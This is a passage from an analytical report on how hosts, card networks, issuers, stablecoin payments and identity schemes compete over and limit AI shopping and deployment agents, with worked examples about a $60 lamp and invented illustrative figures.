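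The table makes the large clouds look more restrictive towards agents than they are, because it covers only opening an account, and most established companies already have one. Once a person has signed in, an agent can work in the account for hours. AWS's documentation for China describes a session that automatically renews its credentials every 15 minutes for up to 12 hours. A human step at sign-up therefore doesn't hinder an existing AWS customer that puts another agent to work. It mainly affects new customers, and agents that nobody is supervising when they need a host.

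### Whether the hosts are reacting to one another

In a blog post, Cloudflare gives competition as one reason for its temporary accounts. It writes that when a background agent reaches a step that needs a browser, the agent "gets stuck and may choose to deploy elsewhere". Cloudflare also notes that agent platforms are building their own ways to put code online without a separate sign-up. If they succeed, a developer may never choose an outside host. The post is fairly direct evidence that fear of losing agents' business influenced the decision, though a company's account of its own motives is not neutral.

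There is less evidence that hosts loosened their limits in response to one another. Netlify acted before Cloudflare and both chose a one-hour window, so Cloudflare may have copied Netlify. But the two companies may also have noticed the same problem in the same spring and separately decided that an hour was a sensible length for a preview. Demand from coding agents grew so fast that hosts might have changed their sign-up even without pressure from rivals.

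In a race to the bottom, hosts would also keep loosening limits after the first round, with one offering a two-hour window and another offering a day. In late August, Cloudflare's window was still 60 minutes and it still required the proof of work, though it had made the feature available to more people by opening it to platforms. On this evidence, hosts have competed mainly to remove the human step and have been slower to relax the limits that replaced it.

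The order in which companies acted fits the earlier prediction that companies with smaller market shares gain most from loosening limits first. Netlify and Cloudflare let agents deploy without a person while the three largest clouds still required one, and AWS's new sign-up is still for people. AWS has not presented the change as a response to agents or to any rival, though it does offer the script for connecting an agent.

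AWS tells companies with regulated workloads, such as health records covered by US privacy law, to use its standard sign-up instead of the lighter one, which doesn't give access to all AWS services. The simpler explanation is that regulated customers need settings a quick sign-up can't provide, but this is also what one would expect if hosts loosen limits where customers can move most easily.

### How many hosts a deployer can use

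Stripe's catalogue gives a better idea of the hosting options for a new project than shares of total cloud spending, in which large, long-standing customers weigh heavily. It lists more than 60 providers, of which 14 have hosting among their main categories, including Cloudflare, Netlify, Vercel, Fly.io, Render and Railway. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft are not among them. The 14 aren't interchangeable, since Wix and WordPress.com mainly host websites, while E2B and Daytona offer sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code. For an ordinary web application, though, a deployer that wants to change hosts has several real substitutes, and an agent can open an account with any of them in much the same way.

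These hosts do all depend on Stripe. Stripe's terms let it suspend a developer's access to Stripe Projects at any time and for any reason, and the developer would then lose the easy way to sign up with all 14. The developer could still sign up with each host directly, but that takes longer and may require a person. Some small hosts also advertise service without identity checks, so developers would have alternatives even if the best-known companies acted together.

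Deployers are tied to a host mostly by the data, credentials and host-specific code they have accumulated there. A developer can share a Stripe Projects link that recreates a project's list of services, but the link creates new copies of those services without their data. Stripe also doesn't copy passwords and keys into the live host's settings, so these need to be handled separately. A program written for Cloudflare's own databases and queues would probably need changes before it could run elsewhere. An agent may be able to make those changes quickly, but someone still has to check that the move didn't lose any data while customers were using the site.

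Accounts that one company opens for its customers at another can be especially hard to leave. A Hacker News user quoted by InfoQ recalled that Fly.io used to create accounts for its customers at Sentry, an error-monitoring service. Customers could reach these accounts only through Fly.io and could not transfer them. The same user complained of painful migrations from databases that Vercel had set up with partners. These are one person's recollections. Stripe says its tool creates resources in accounts that the developer owns, which should avoid the worst of the problem.

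Hosts have reasons to make switching easier for their rivals' customers and harder for their own. EdgeOne publishes guides for moving from Vercel, Netlify and Cloudflare Pages to its own platform. When Cloudflare launched the Stripe protocol, it offered $100,000 in credits to new start-ups that incorporate through Stripe. Credits attract a company before it has chosen a host, and by the time they run out, it may have a live product that is hard to move.

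### Who pays when a hosted agent does harm

Stripe's terms make the deployer responsible for everything an agent buys, even if the agent exceeded its authority or acted on a bug or a hallucination, unless Stripe made a technical error. Deployers must also declare that they are acting as businesses, not consumers, which probably makes it harder for them to claim consumer protections. Vercel has also addressed responsibility for agents in its terms, introducing a category for outside tools, including agents, that a customer lets into its account.

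The host does carry some of the risk. Under the same terms, it is the merchant of record, the seller responsible for the charge, so it would normally have to deal with a payment made with a stolen card. Hosts therefore have a reason to want reliable identity checks on paid accounts. Stripe reserves the right to verify a developer's identity, but it doesn't screen the providers in its catalogue for security or legal compliance.

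A person deceived by a page that an agent put online is not a party to any of these agreements, and the host, as noted earlier, bears almost none of that person's loss. InfoQ quotes a commenter who said sarcastically that registering domains by hand had been holding back their ability to commit fraud. Sign-up steps never stopped determined fraudsters, but they added effort to each attempt.

That helps explain which limits have survived on temporary accounts. The storage caps, one-hour expiry and proof of work all keep Cloudflare from giving away too much computing. They also hinder some abuse, but Cloudflare would want them even if no one else were at risk. Keeping temporary programs on workers.dev does more for the public, but it also serves Cloudflare's interests. If scams became common there, browsers and email filters might distrust every address under the domain, including those of paying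 customers.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when nobody claims the account. Ronald Simons, founder of Treenia, said in a comment that InfoQ (2026) quoted in July that temporary credentials solve the deployment problem but leave open how to establish ownership and accountability over time. A paid account opened through Stripe at least has a signed-in user and a payment method behind it. With an unclaimed temporary account, Cloudflare may have only the technical traces of whoever ran the command, and the page will be gone if a victim complains the next day.

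## Payments: card networks, card issuers, processors and stablecoins

Card payments, unlike hosting, have an established way to reverse a purchase and decide which company absorbs the loss. Losses don't fall equally on all payment companies, and in November 2026 the largest US card issuers differed considerably in how they treated agents' purchases.

### From the checkout to the cardholder's bank

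Suppose the agent shopping for a desk lamp finds one for $60, and its deployer has given it a card. The agent enters the card details at the shop's checkout. The shop's processor, a company such as Stripe or Adyen that handles payments for merchants, passes the request to the acquirer, which is the shop's bank. The acquirer sends it through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that gave the cardholder the card. The issuer approves or declines the payment, and the decision returns along the same route.

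Any of these companies can stop the purchase. The shop can block the agent from its pages, and its fraud-screening service can reject the order before it reaches a bank. A processor or acquirer can decline the payment or stop serving the shop. The network can reject payments that break its rules, and it can penalize an acquirer whose merchants cause trouble. An issuer can decline charges only on its own cards.

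If a thief used the card, the issuer normally refunds the cardholder and recovers the money from the shop through a chargeback, a forced reversal of the payment. If the shop can't cover the chargeback, the acquirer has to. But if the issuer confirmed the buyer's identity through the 3-D Secure protocol during the purchase, the issuer usually bears the loss.

That protocol works badly for agents. FBT Gibbons, a US law firm, explains that the issuer's system can examine up to 150 pieces of data about the purchase, including the buyer's device and behaviour. An agent may connect from a data centre and doesn't type or scroll as a person does, so the system requires more proof, such as a code sent by text message. The agent can't receive the code, and the purchase times out. An issuer can therefore block many agents without having decided to.

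Liability for an agent's mistake is harder to assign than liability for theft. FBT Gibbons imagines a customer who asks an agent for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. Under the US rules on electronic transfers, which cover debit cards, the purchase may count as authorized because the customer gave the agent access, so the customer may have no right to dispute it. Different rules cover credit cards, but a card issuer can make much the same argument.

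### Agentic tokens and Visa's rules

Card networks want agents to pay with agentic tokens, which the networks issue for agents to use in place of card numbers. According to a Wall Street Journal story of 13 November 2026, which Mint republished, each token comes with other data, including what the customer wants to buy, the most the agent may spend, and whether the agent counts as trusted.

Abhijeet Ramesh, a Visa executive, described Visa's version in Mynavi News' *Visaに聞く「エージェンティックコマース」の現在地* (2026). The customer passes a biometric check when adding a card. Before a purchase, the customer sees what the agent is about to do, such as buy one pair of shoes for $200, and passes another check. The agent can't spend more than that amount. No other agent can use the token, and it wouldn't work if a thief typed it into another service.

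OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, follows this pattern. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, which fits into a shop's existing checkout. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) notes that fraud-screening systems may still reject legitimate purchases by agents, because retailers tuned those systems to stop automated checkouts.

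Visa has also written agents into its rules. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026), an article from the firm FBT Gibbons, dates Visa's framework to 18 April 2026. According to the article, Visa's Core Rules now require an agent's transaction to use the token that Visa provisioned and to include identity verification that follows the specifications of Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's set of products for agents. At the time of the article, Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents, and Mastercard governed them through its products instead. FBT Gibbons used generative AI to help prepare the article and paraphrases Visa's rule without quoting it, so the rule's exact scope is less certain than its general direction.

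A deployer can't switch this limit off, and since it applies across Visa's network, a bank can't openly compete for agents by dropping it. Visa also certifies agents before letting them use Intelligent Commerce, so it can exclude them. But the limit only applies to payments identified as an agent's. If an agent types an ordinary card number into an ordinary checkout, the payment looks like any other online purchase. Shopify has the same problem with agents that use the pages it made for people.

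### The split among card issuers

Citing unnamed people, the Journal reported that JPMorgan Chase, the largest US credit-card issuer by purchase volume, had been blocking agents when customers gave the agents their card details, and had been slow to allow other methods that its rivals were trying. Agents were meanwhile using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup when customers enabled it.

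The three banks that let agents use their cards have still, like Chase, restricted agents' access to customers' deposit accounts. An issuer has more to lose by refusing agents on cards, because many customers also carry a rival's card. PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, found that 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent lines up a $300 purchase. If their first choice doesn't work, they can pick another card, and the first issuer loses the sale. Nearly all of this business is movable, in the sense used in the earlier example.

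Accepting agents also has drawbacks. Some payment executives told the Journal that they were already seeing more returns than when people shop for themselves, and more fraud, such as agents buying from fake shops that never deliver. They gave no rates. They also worried that agents would get better at collecting card rewards, which would make premium cards more expensive for banks to offer.

Some banks plan to pass part of the cost of the harm that agents do to the cardholder. Executives said their banks would tell customers that letting an agent shop with a card is like giving the card to a relative or friend. If that position holds up in disputes, issuers will pay for less of the harm and have less reason to limit agents, even if agents become no safer.

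### A way around Chase

Stripe's digital wallet, Link, has more than 300 million users and lets agents pay with agentic tokens from Visa and Mastercard. Chase has disagreed with Stripe over the token technology and has been slow to implement it. Stripe has therefore used one-time virtual cards for Chase cards and some others.

For the lamp, Stripe creates a virtual card worth exactly $60, and the shop charges it. Just after that payment goes through, Stripe charges $60 to the customer's Chase card to cover the purchase. Chase did not issue the virtual card, so the shop never asked Chase to approve the sale. Chase could still decline Stripe's charge, but by then the agent has bought the lamp, and Stripe would presumably have to recover the $60 some other way.

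An issuer that refuses to support agents therefore has limited control over whether they use its credit. Chase can withhold its card numbers from agents, but to stop them from buying on its credit, it would also have to refuse charges from Stripe, a processor that millions of people use for ordinary shopping. Refusing may also leave Chase with less information. With an agentic token, Chase would have seen that an agent was buying and what the customer had asked for, but it may see neither in a charge from Stripe.

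The workaround costs the shop money, even though the shop had no part in the dispute between Stripe and Chase. The fee on a card sale depends on the type of card, and the virtual card counts as a commercial card, which on average costs merchants more than the customer's own card would have. If the difference were one percentage point (a made-up figure), the lamp shop would lose another 60 cents. Temporary cards have also made returns harder to process. Merchants have complained to Visa and Mastercard about the fees, according to the Journal's sources.

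### Why other banks doubt that they can spot agents

Executives at other large banks told the Journal that identifying agents and shutting them off would be difficult or impossible. The 3-D Secure system that FBT Gibbons describes detects the absence of typing, but only on purchases for which the shop or its processor requests the check. Without that check, the issuer has little more than a card number, an amount and a merchant's name. An agent that works through the customer's own browser can also connect from the customer's usual internet address, which makes it harder to identify.

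Chase's block therefore probably catches only some agents. A stricter block would stop more, but it would also decline more purchases by people with unusual habits, who might then stop using the card. A bank that can't enforce a ban has a reason to prefer tokens even if it dislikes agents, since the alternative may be agents it can't detect. The Journal reports that some banks would rather customers use Link than give agents their raw card numbers.

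Michael Spelfogel, president of the card technology company Cardless, said that banks could slow agents' spending for "a year or two" but couldn't stop it. He has an interest in the outcome because Cardless is working with the card networks to enable that spending. Still, the virtual card supports his point.

### What changed after the report

Mastercard then moved against virtual cards. According to iProUP's *Mastercard presentó su plan para los pagos con agentes de IA* (2026), Mastercard's chief product officer, Jorn Lambert, said at a company event in Miami that AI platforms may not use virtual card numbers for agents' purchases because they hide who is behind a transaction. He said Mastercard had switched entirely to agentic tokens the week before. The article appeared on 3 December, so the switch came about two weeks after the Journal's story.

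Lambert set two other conditions for AI companies such as OpenAI. They may not add a fee or capture data, and Mastercard will monitor each agent's fraud, approval rate and complaints and restrict agents that fall short. The iProUP article relies on another outlet, Chócale, and mentions neither Stripe nor Chase.

If the ban covers cards like Stripe's, Mastercard has blocked a route on its own network that Chase could not block by itself. A Chase customer who wants an agent to buy a lamp would then need Chase to accept tokens, or would have to use a different card or a virtual card on another network. Visa's rule might prohibit the virtual card too, depending on whether Visa treats a virtual-card purchase as an agent's transaction.

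Mastercard also had commercial reasons. The token is its own product, and PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported in October that Mastercard wanted agents to use the card the customer had chosen and keep its rewards and controls. A virtual card separates the shop from that card. Merchants' complaints pushed Mastercard in the same direction. Merchants are better placed to get a loophole closed than the people who breathed the exhaust in New York, because they deal directly with the networks, which need them to keep accepting cards.

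American Express, however, widened access to ChatGPT Wallet. By 4 December it had extended the wallet from OpenAI's Pro subscribers to its Plus users, according to *Amex extends ChatGPT Wallet to Plus users* (Apetrei, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) advertises a security check for every purchase, but the company doesn't expect to keep that check forever. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, within limits on amount, category or time. Hosts have already replaced a human step with caps in this way.

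Regulators may slow the loosening of limits. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a new framework that puts autonomous payment agents in the highest risk tier. A bank that drops the approval step may now have to justify the decision to an examiner as well as to its customers.

### Paying with stablecoins through x402

An agent that needs price data rather than a lamp may not need a card at all. It can pay with stablecoins through x402, in these steps:

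1. The agent asks a server for the data.
2. The server replies with the web's "payment required" code, 402, and asks for payment.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization to transfer that amount, in practice in USDC, a stablecoin worth one US dollar.
4. The agent sends the signed authorization to the server.
5. A third company, the facilitator, checks the authorization and carries out the transfer on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.
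6. The server delivers the data.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of agents that use blockchains, notes that the payer pays no blockchain transaction fee. The seller needs no acquirer and the buyer needs no issuer, so a refusal by Chase has no effect on the payment. Neither side can demand a reversal through the protocol.

Three companies have built services with spending controls for this sort of purchase, in which software buys from software.

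| Service | Status | Limits available | Who sets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore Payments | Preview since 7 May 2026 | Spending limit for each session | The developer |
| Cloudflare Wallets | Announced in August 2026, for release in the following months | Spending caps, approved merchants, transaction limits | The owner of the main account |
| Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines | Introduced in June 2026, with a completed pilot in Singapore | Permitted purchases and spending limits | The business that runs the agent |

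AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) describes how AgentCore Payments carries out the x402 steps on the agent's behalf. The developer connects a wallet from Coinbase or from Stripe's wallet service, Privy, and sets a limit for the session. AWS enforces the limit outside the agent, so an agent that misreads its task still can't exceed the limit.

In Cloudflare's design, the owner keeps funds in an Account Wallet and gives each agent a Virtual Wallet with its own budget, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare gives AI agents wallets with built-in spending controls*. An agent with $10 can try several inexpensive data services without a person approving each one, and it can ask for more money if it runs out. The agent can also show an address that reveals whom it works for, but Cloudflare makes this optional and lets sellers decide whether to favour agents that show it.

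With Mastercard's service, a business issues credentials to its agents, and Mastercard checks the limits when an agent pays. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that merchants can see which business an agent is acting for and that every transaction leaves a record for auditors. In the Singapore pilot, an agent bought digital services within limits the business had set.

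As with Stripe's spending caps, the deployer chooses the limits. AWS, Cloudflare and Mastercard are selling control as a feature, and competition should improve it because customers want it. But competition gives these companies much less reason to impose a cap that the deployer can't raise.

### What the payment counts measure

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) argues that the total number of payments made through x402 can't measure adoption, because an interested party can inflate it almost for free. People who believe that agents already have an economy of their own often cite that total, which is in the hundreds of millions. The paper examined x402 payments on the blockchain Base and made a less detailed count on another blockchain, Solana.

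The facilitator pays the blockchain's fee, so someone with two wallets could send the same cent back and forth a million times. That would add a million payments to the total although no agent had bought anything, and the record wouldn't show that one person controlled both wallets. Ling and colleagues therefore trace who paid whom and sort the payments by what can be proved from the records.

The count can also include payments that didn't use x402, because on the blockchain an x402 payment looks the same as any other USDC transfer that uses the same kind of signed authorization. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* therefore treats the number of such transfers as an upper bound. This problem and the previous one both make x402 look bigger than it is. AWS's figure of more than 10,000 x402 endpoints, meaning addresses where an agent can buy something, doesn't measure what agents have bought.

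The card networks have published less. In September Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said that people had adopted agents for shopping but not yet for paying, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). In mid-November the Journal described the number of card purchases by agents as small. Ramesh was more upbeat, telling Mynavi News that purchases by agents were starting to appear on Visa's network, mainly for travel, groceries, food delivery and cheap electronics, and that their scale was already too large to ignore. Volume may have grown, since Meta's shopping agent Muse and ChatGPT Wallet both arrived that autumn, but neither executive gave a verifiable figure.

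### Whether stablecoins can replace cards

Stablecoins are a real substitute for cards when buying the price data, and may even be better, because card fees can exceed the price of a single data request. They mostly aren't a substitute when buying the lamp. Lambert put the number of merchants that take Mastercard at about 200 million, or 20,000 for each x402 endpoint that AWS mentions. This comparison is rough because one seller can run many endpoints. What the endpoints sell matters more than their number, and AWS lists data services, software tools, web content and other agents.

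A company could issue a card that draws on a stablecoin balance, which would let an agent shop wherever merchants accept cards. But the purchase would still run through a card network, under that network's rules. A deployer can therefore use stablecoins to escape card limits only when the seller accepts stablecoins directly.

Sellers have some reason to prefer stablecoins to cards, because they avoid chargebacks, including those that follow an agent's mistake. FBT Gibbons points out that a customer whose agent pays through x402 has none of the dispute rights that come with a card. Hardly anyone will care about that for a request that costs a fraction of a cent, but most buyers should care if they are buying a television.

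Stablecoin issuers have some control too. Many can freeze tokens or reverse a transfer, though FBT Gibbons says that most currently wait for a request from a court or a government agency. In practice, x402 payments use USDC, and its issuer, Circle, can freeze tokens whichever wallet or facilitator the agent uses, which makes it more powerful than Chase in that respect. But a freeze usually comes after the harm, and the issuer doesn't check whether an agent bought the right thing. A deployer whose wallet is frozen may also be able to open another and fund it from elsewhere.

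Card networks may have responded to stablecoins by adding products of their own. Visa (2026) announced stablecoin settlement on 10 June, along with a registry of agents and a way to score them. Mastercard introduced Agent Pay for Machines the same month, a few weeks after AWS's preview. The timing doesn't prove that stablecoins prompted either company to act, but both kept or added checks as they entered this market.

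Cards may face stronger competition from bank transfers. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Gives Bank Accounts a Bigger Role in AI Shopping* (2026) describes a plan by Mastercard and Thailand's Krungthai Bank to let agents pay from customers' bank accounts, possibly through PromptPay, the country's instant payment system. In countries with instant payment systems, shoppers could have a substitute for cards that ordinary shops already accept. Mastercard is helping to build the Thai version, so shoppers who switched to it from cards would still be using Mastercard.

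### Competition over who covers an agent's mistakes

Payment companies can also attract customers by promising to pay when an agent gets something wrong. American Express offers cover for agent errors, and is well placed to do so because it runs its own network and issues many of the cards that use it, so it doesn't first have to persuade thousands of banks. Meta, which is outside the payment system, has made a similar offer with Muse, which came with free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss, price drops and other problems, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*.

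A company that covers agents' errors has its own reason to keep approval steps and spending caps, while banks that compare an agent to a friend with a borrowed card have less reason to keep them. The two approaches could coexist, with cautious shoppers choosing the card that covers errors. PYMNTS reports that 6% of shoppers would let an agent make a purchase on its own, which suggests that reassuring shoppers could be very valuable to a card company.

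The value of the cover depends on what counts as an error. Ramesh says Visa's chargeback rules can deal with an agent that buys shoes in the wrong colour. Lambert wants banks to tell customers that they are responsible for mistakes in the instructions they give an agent. These positions are compatible if someone can establish what the customer asked for. Mastercard's tokens include a signed record of the request for this purpose, but if the request was only "buy me running shoes", the record won't settle a dispute about colour.

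Generous cover may also weaken supervision, as rollbacks can. It protects the buyer, but a shop that ships the wrong shoes and takes them back still loses time and postage.

### Switching costs, substitutes and losses in payments

The cost of switching, the number of real substitutes and the share of the loss differ at each point in the payment chain.

Switching between card networks is easy. A customer can pick a different card, and Visa (2026) says that Intelligent Commerce Connect, which it unveiled in April, works with other networks as well as its own. But an agent that leaves all the networks loses access to most shops. Although networks don't usually fund refunds, they suffer if merchants or banks start turning agents away. Because the networks have few substitutes and merchants complain, Visa and Mastercard have been able to tighten their rules while competing for the same agents.

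A card issuer is much easier to replace. Anyone with a second card can switch in seconds, and Stripe showed that customers may be able to keep using Chase without its consent. Issuers bear losses from fraud, which helps explain why Chase holds back. But a refusal by one issuer, even the largest, mostly moves purchases to other cards. Contract terms that make cardholders bear the losses are likely to spread among issuers more easily than refusals, because shoppers seldom read the terms before choosing a card.

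Processors serve both merchants and shoppers. A merchant can choose Stripe, Adyen or Checkout.com, but switching means reworking its checkout. A shopper can change wallets more easily. Stripe earns more when agents buy more. With the virtual card, it took on the risk that the second charge would fail, while merchants paid the higher fee. Processors seem to have the strongest reason of any company in the card chain to loosen limits, but they depend on the networks, and Mastercard's ban suggests that a network can quickly withdraw a method a processor relies on.

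The number of substitutes for a stablecoin depends on which tokens sellers accept. An agent can get another token within minutes, but can't spend it with a seller that takes only USDC. The issuer bears almost none of the loss from a bad purchase, so it has little reason of its own to limit agents. If an agent spends $40 in USDC on worthless data, the seller keeps the money, and the buyer has no bank or card network to ask for a refund.

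## Identity and access to websites: who vouches for an agent and who lets it in

A seller's website can block an agent even if the agent has money to spend. A site that wants to treat agents differently from people, or from one another, needs to know who sent them, and it usually has to take someone else's word for this. A site, merchant or bank that decides whether to trust an identity vouched for by another company is called a relying party.

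The traditional clues to a visitor's identity don't prove much. Software visiting a website normally gives its name with each request, but any program can use another program's name. *Verify an AI Agent*, a guide for developers, warns that senders can also forge internet addresses and hostnames.

### How an agent signs its requests

Web Bot Auth, which Shopify and Cloudflare both use, adds a cryptographic signature to each request. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* sets out the steps:

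1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key lets others check them.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own domain. It also signs the directory, so that nobody else can copy it and register in the operator's name.
3. The operator sends Cloudflare the directory's address, and Cloudflare decides whether to add the bot to its list.
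4. The agent signs each request. The signature covers the domain that the request is going to and the location of the key directory, and it expires, often after about a minute.
5. Cloudflare looks up the key and checks the signature, and the site's rules then admit or block the agent.

A thief who copied an agent's signed request to the lamp shop couldn't use it at any other shop, because the domain would be wrong. The copy would soon stop working at the lamp shop too.

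A valid signature proves only that someone with a registered key sent the request. Any vouching for the agent happens when the key is registered. Lee and Becker write in *Your site, your rules*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, that Cloudflare calls a bot Verified only after its operator shows that it represents itself honestly and doesn't abuse the access it gets. Until July 2026 Cloudflare let Verified bots in by default. Now a Verified bot gets in only if the site also allows its category, such as search crawlers or agents.

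Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is meant specifically for shopping. In *Mastercard, Visa embrace agentic AI*, Adams describes it as a framework for recognizing trusted agents, telling them apart from rogue ones and guiding how they communicate. Visa wants shops to identify agents that intend to buy, and to give customers they already know more personal service, without writing any code. Its partners include Adyen, Shopify, Stripe and Microsoft. The shop still decides whether to sell, but it relies on a framework from a company that earns money when agents buy.

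### Which software, whom it acts for and what it may do

Suppose the lamp shop receives a signed request from Browserbase, which runs web browsers that other companies' agents control. The shop can tell from the signature which software sent the request, but not which of Browserbase's customers is behind it or whether that customer agreed to spend $60.

In Cloudflare's category of "signed agents", users direct the agents but the browsing platform signs the requests, as Lee explains in *The age of agents*. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an agent made by the payments company Block. Lee and Becker later proposed that intermediaries name the operator behind a request in an extra line attached to it. A site could then admit one operator and refuse another that uses the same platform, but it would have to trust the intermediary to name the operator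 truthfully.

Cloudflare's cloudflare.pay, announced on 4 August 2026, is meant to show whom an agent acts for. An agent could present itself to a merchant as research.example.cloudflare.pay, which would identify it as belonging to the account "example". Search Engine Journal reported that Cloudflare had opened reservations for these names, but that most of the functions were not yet available. The name gives a merchant an account to hold responsible, but it doesn't show that the account's owner approved a purchase.

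In October 2026, Meta and the customer service company Sierra announced Personal Agent Protocol, known as Poppy, which mainly deals with permission. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent guide, describes how a visit works under the first draft. The agent reads a file on the company's site that lists the ways to sign in and complete tasks. It can check stock as a guest. If the task needs an account, the customer signs in on the company's own page, or uses credentials already set up with the agent, and grants either read-only or write access. The company decides what agents can do. Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* gives the example of a hotel that lets any agent search for rooms but requires the user's approval for a booking.

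### What the issuers check

Poppy doesn't require anyone to vet the agent beforehand. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes a product from Descope, an identity company, that handles Poppy for businesses. It identifies agents from metadata documents, with no prior registration, and ties each session to the agent's key, so the business can tell that the same agent is still using the session. The business also has the customer's own sign-in, but no third party's assessment of the agent. Web Bot Auth, as Cloudflare runs it, includes some vetting of the operator but provides no evidence about the customer.

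Proof, another identity company, verifies the people agents act for. According to PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*, which carries the company's announcement, a person keeps a verified legal identity in a digital wallet and uses it to sign the exact terms of a transaction. If the agent then changes the amount or the recipient, the signature no longer matches. The signature establishes both whom the agent acts for and what it may do, but the process requires more of the customer than most people would accept for a small purchase such as a lamp.

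It is harder to tell what some other issuers check. Mastercard is working with Skyfire, which sells "know your agent" technology, to help banks and merchants recognize trusted agents. The Paypers' account of the announcement doesn't specify what an agent's owner must show Skyfire for the agent to count as trusted. A bank would need to know that before giving the designation much weight.

Okta and Microsoft manage employees' logins for many companies and are obvious candidates to manage identities for those companies' agents too. Inside one company, the company that deploys an agent is usually also the one relying on its identity, so the customer paying for the identity also suffers if it is unreliable. Providers should therefore be less likely to check these identities carelessly than ones meant for other organizations' websites.

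Sometimes a site only needs evidence that a real person is behind the agent. World, a company that scans people's eyes to establish that each is a distinct human, provides such evidence. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes another method, Private Access Control Tokens, which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that already recognizes a person from logins or past purchases issues an anonymous token, which the person's agent can show to other sites.

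| Scheme | What the relying party learns | What someone checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth through Cloudflare | Which operator or browsing platform sent the request | Control of the key, honest self-description, no abuse of access |
| cloudflare.pay | Which Cloudflare account the agent belongs to | That the agent belongs to the account |
| Poppy | Which agent is visiting, and what access the customer granted | The customer's sign-in, with no vetting of the agent |
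| Proof | A person's legal identity and the terms that the person signed | The person's legal identity |
| Private Access Control Tokens | That another site knows the person behind the agent | Logins, behaviour or past purchases at that site |

### Standards that are still moving

Companies put Web Bot Auth into use before agreeing on its final form. It rests on drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *Verify an AI Agent*, last reviewed on 31 August 2026, notes that no IETF working group had adopted the drafts as a single document. The software vendor Lumar reports in its *Web Bot Auth directory* that a working group adopted a first draft in September. By then OpenAI was signing its agents' requests, an Amazon service for running agents was doing so by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai were checking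 signatures.

The drafts also differ. Cloudflare rejects a signed request if one line of it uses the format from later drafts. Fingerprint, another company that detects bots, has its own registration process and follows a later draft than Cloudflare does. An operator may therefore have to register with each checking service and adjust its software for some of them. Small operators will probably start with the service that guards the most sites, which makes it harder for a new service to become established.

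A shared registry format could reduce that advantage. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* explains that a site can import keys from several registries at once, so it can choose whose vouching to accept. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), written by engineers from Cloudflare and Amazon, adds a card on which an operator states its identity, its purpose and how often its agent will send requests. Operators write their own cards, so a card helps a site only if someone checks it or punishes false statements.

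Government work is at an earlier stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an initiative on agent identity. The *Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group* at W3C, a web standards body, cites the initiative as a sign that the problem is urgent. The group says there is still no agreed way to verify an agent's identity, controller and permissions before the agent and a business begin to deal with each other.

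Poppy has spread faster. Sierra's *Bret Taylor* page dates version 1.0 to 13 November 2026, five weeks after the first draft, and says that it is enabled for every Muse user and every Shopify merchant. OpenAI and Visa had joined as design partners by then. But *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, checked the files of three Shopify shops on 17 November and found that all three still used version 0.4, which agents built only for version 1.0 can't read. Signed approvals, and payments tied to them, were still on the roadmap, so a customer couldn't yet use Poppy to give the shop signed proof that she had approved a $60 lamp.

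### Two ways that competition among issuers can go

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful identity check costs an issuer $5 per agent, a careless one costs $1, and issuers charge deployers what the check costs. If every site treats the two issuers' identities alike, a deployer saves $4 by choosing the careless issuer. The careful issuer must then check less carefully or lose business. Issuers are in the same position as the New York garages, and websites are in the same position as the people who breathed the exhaust.

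Now suppose that some sites can tell the issuers apart and refuse identities from the careless one. An honest deployer will pay for the careful check if:

share of sites that refuse × value of access to all sites > $4

If access to every site is worth $20 to a deployer, a careful issuer is the better choice once more than a fifth of sites refuse agents from less careful ones. If access is worth $400, the threshold is 1%. Established businesses are therefore likely to switch to careful issuers early, while someone with a throwaway agent may never switch.

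Refusals can also build on one another. Suppose 100 agents with identities from the careless issuer visit a shop. Two of them defraud it of $40 each, and the other 98 bring it $1 each in profit, so the shop gains $18 by letting them all in. If half of the honest deployers then switch to the careful issuer, the fraudsters stay behind because they would fail its check. The remaining 49 honest agents bring in $49 against $80 of fraud, so the shop does better to refuse every agent from the careless issuer. The honest deployers who stayed then have a reason to leave too.

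For this to work, a site has to know who issued an identity and how carefully that issuer checks. Visitors could easily see TRUSTe's privacy seal on a site but couldn't tell how little it showed about the site's practices.

It could also help if the party relying on an identity paid for it, because the issuer's customer would then want the check to be accurate. Proof lets websites pay for each verified claim, and Descope sells to the businesses that agents visit. A browsing platform such as Browserbase earns its money from the people who use its browsers, so it has more reason to keep sign-up quick.

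### Which condition holds now

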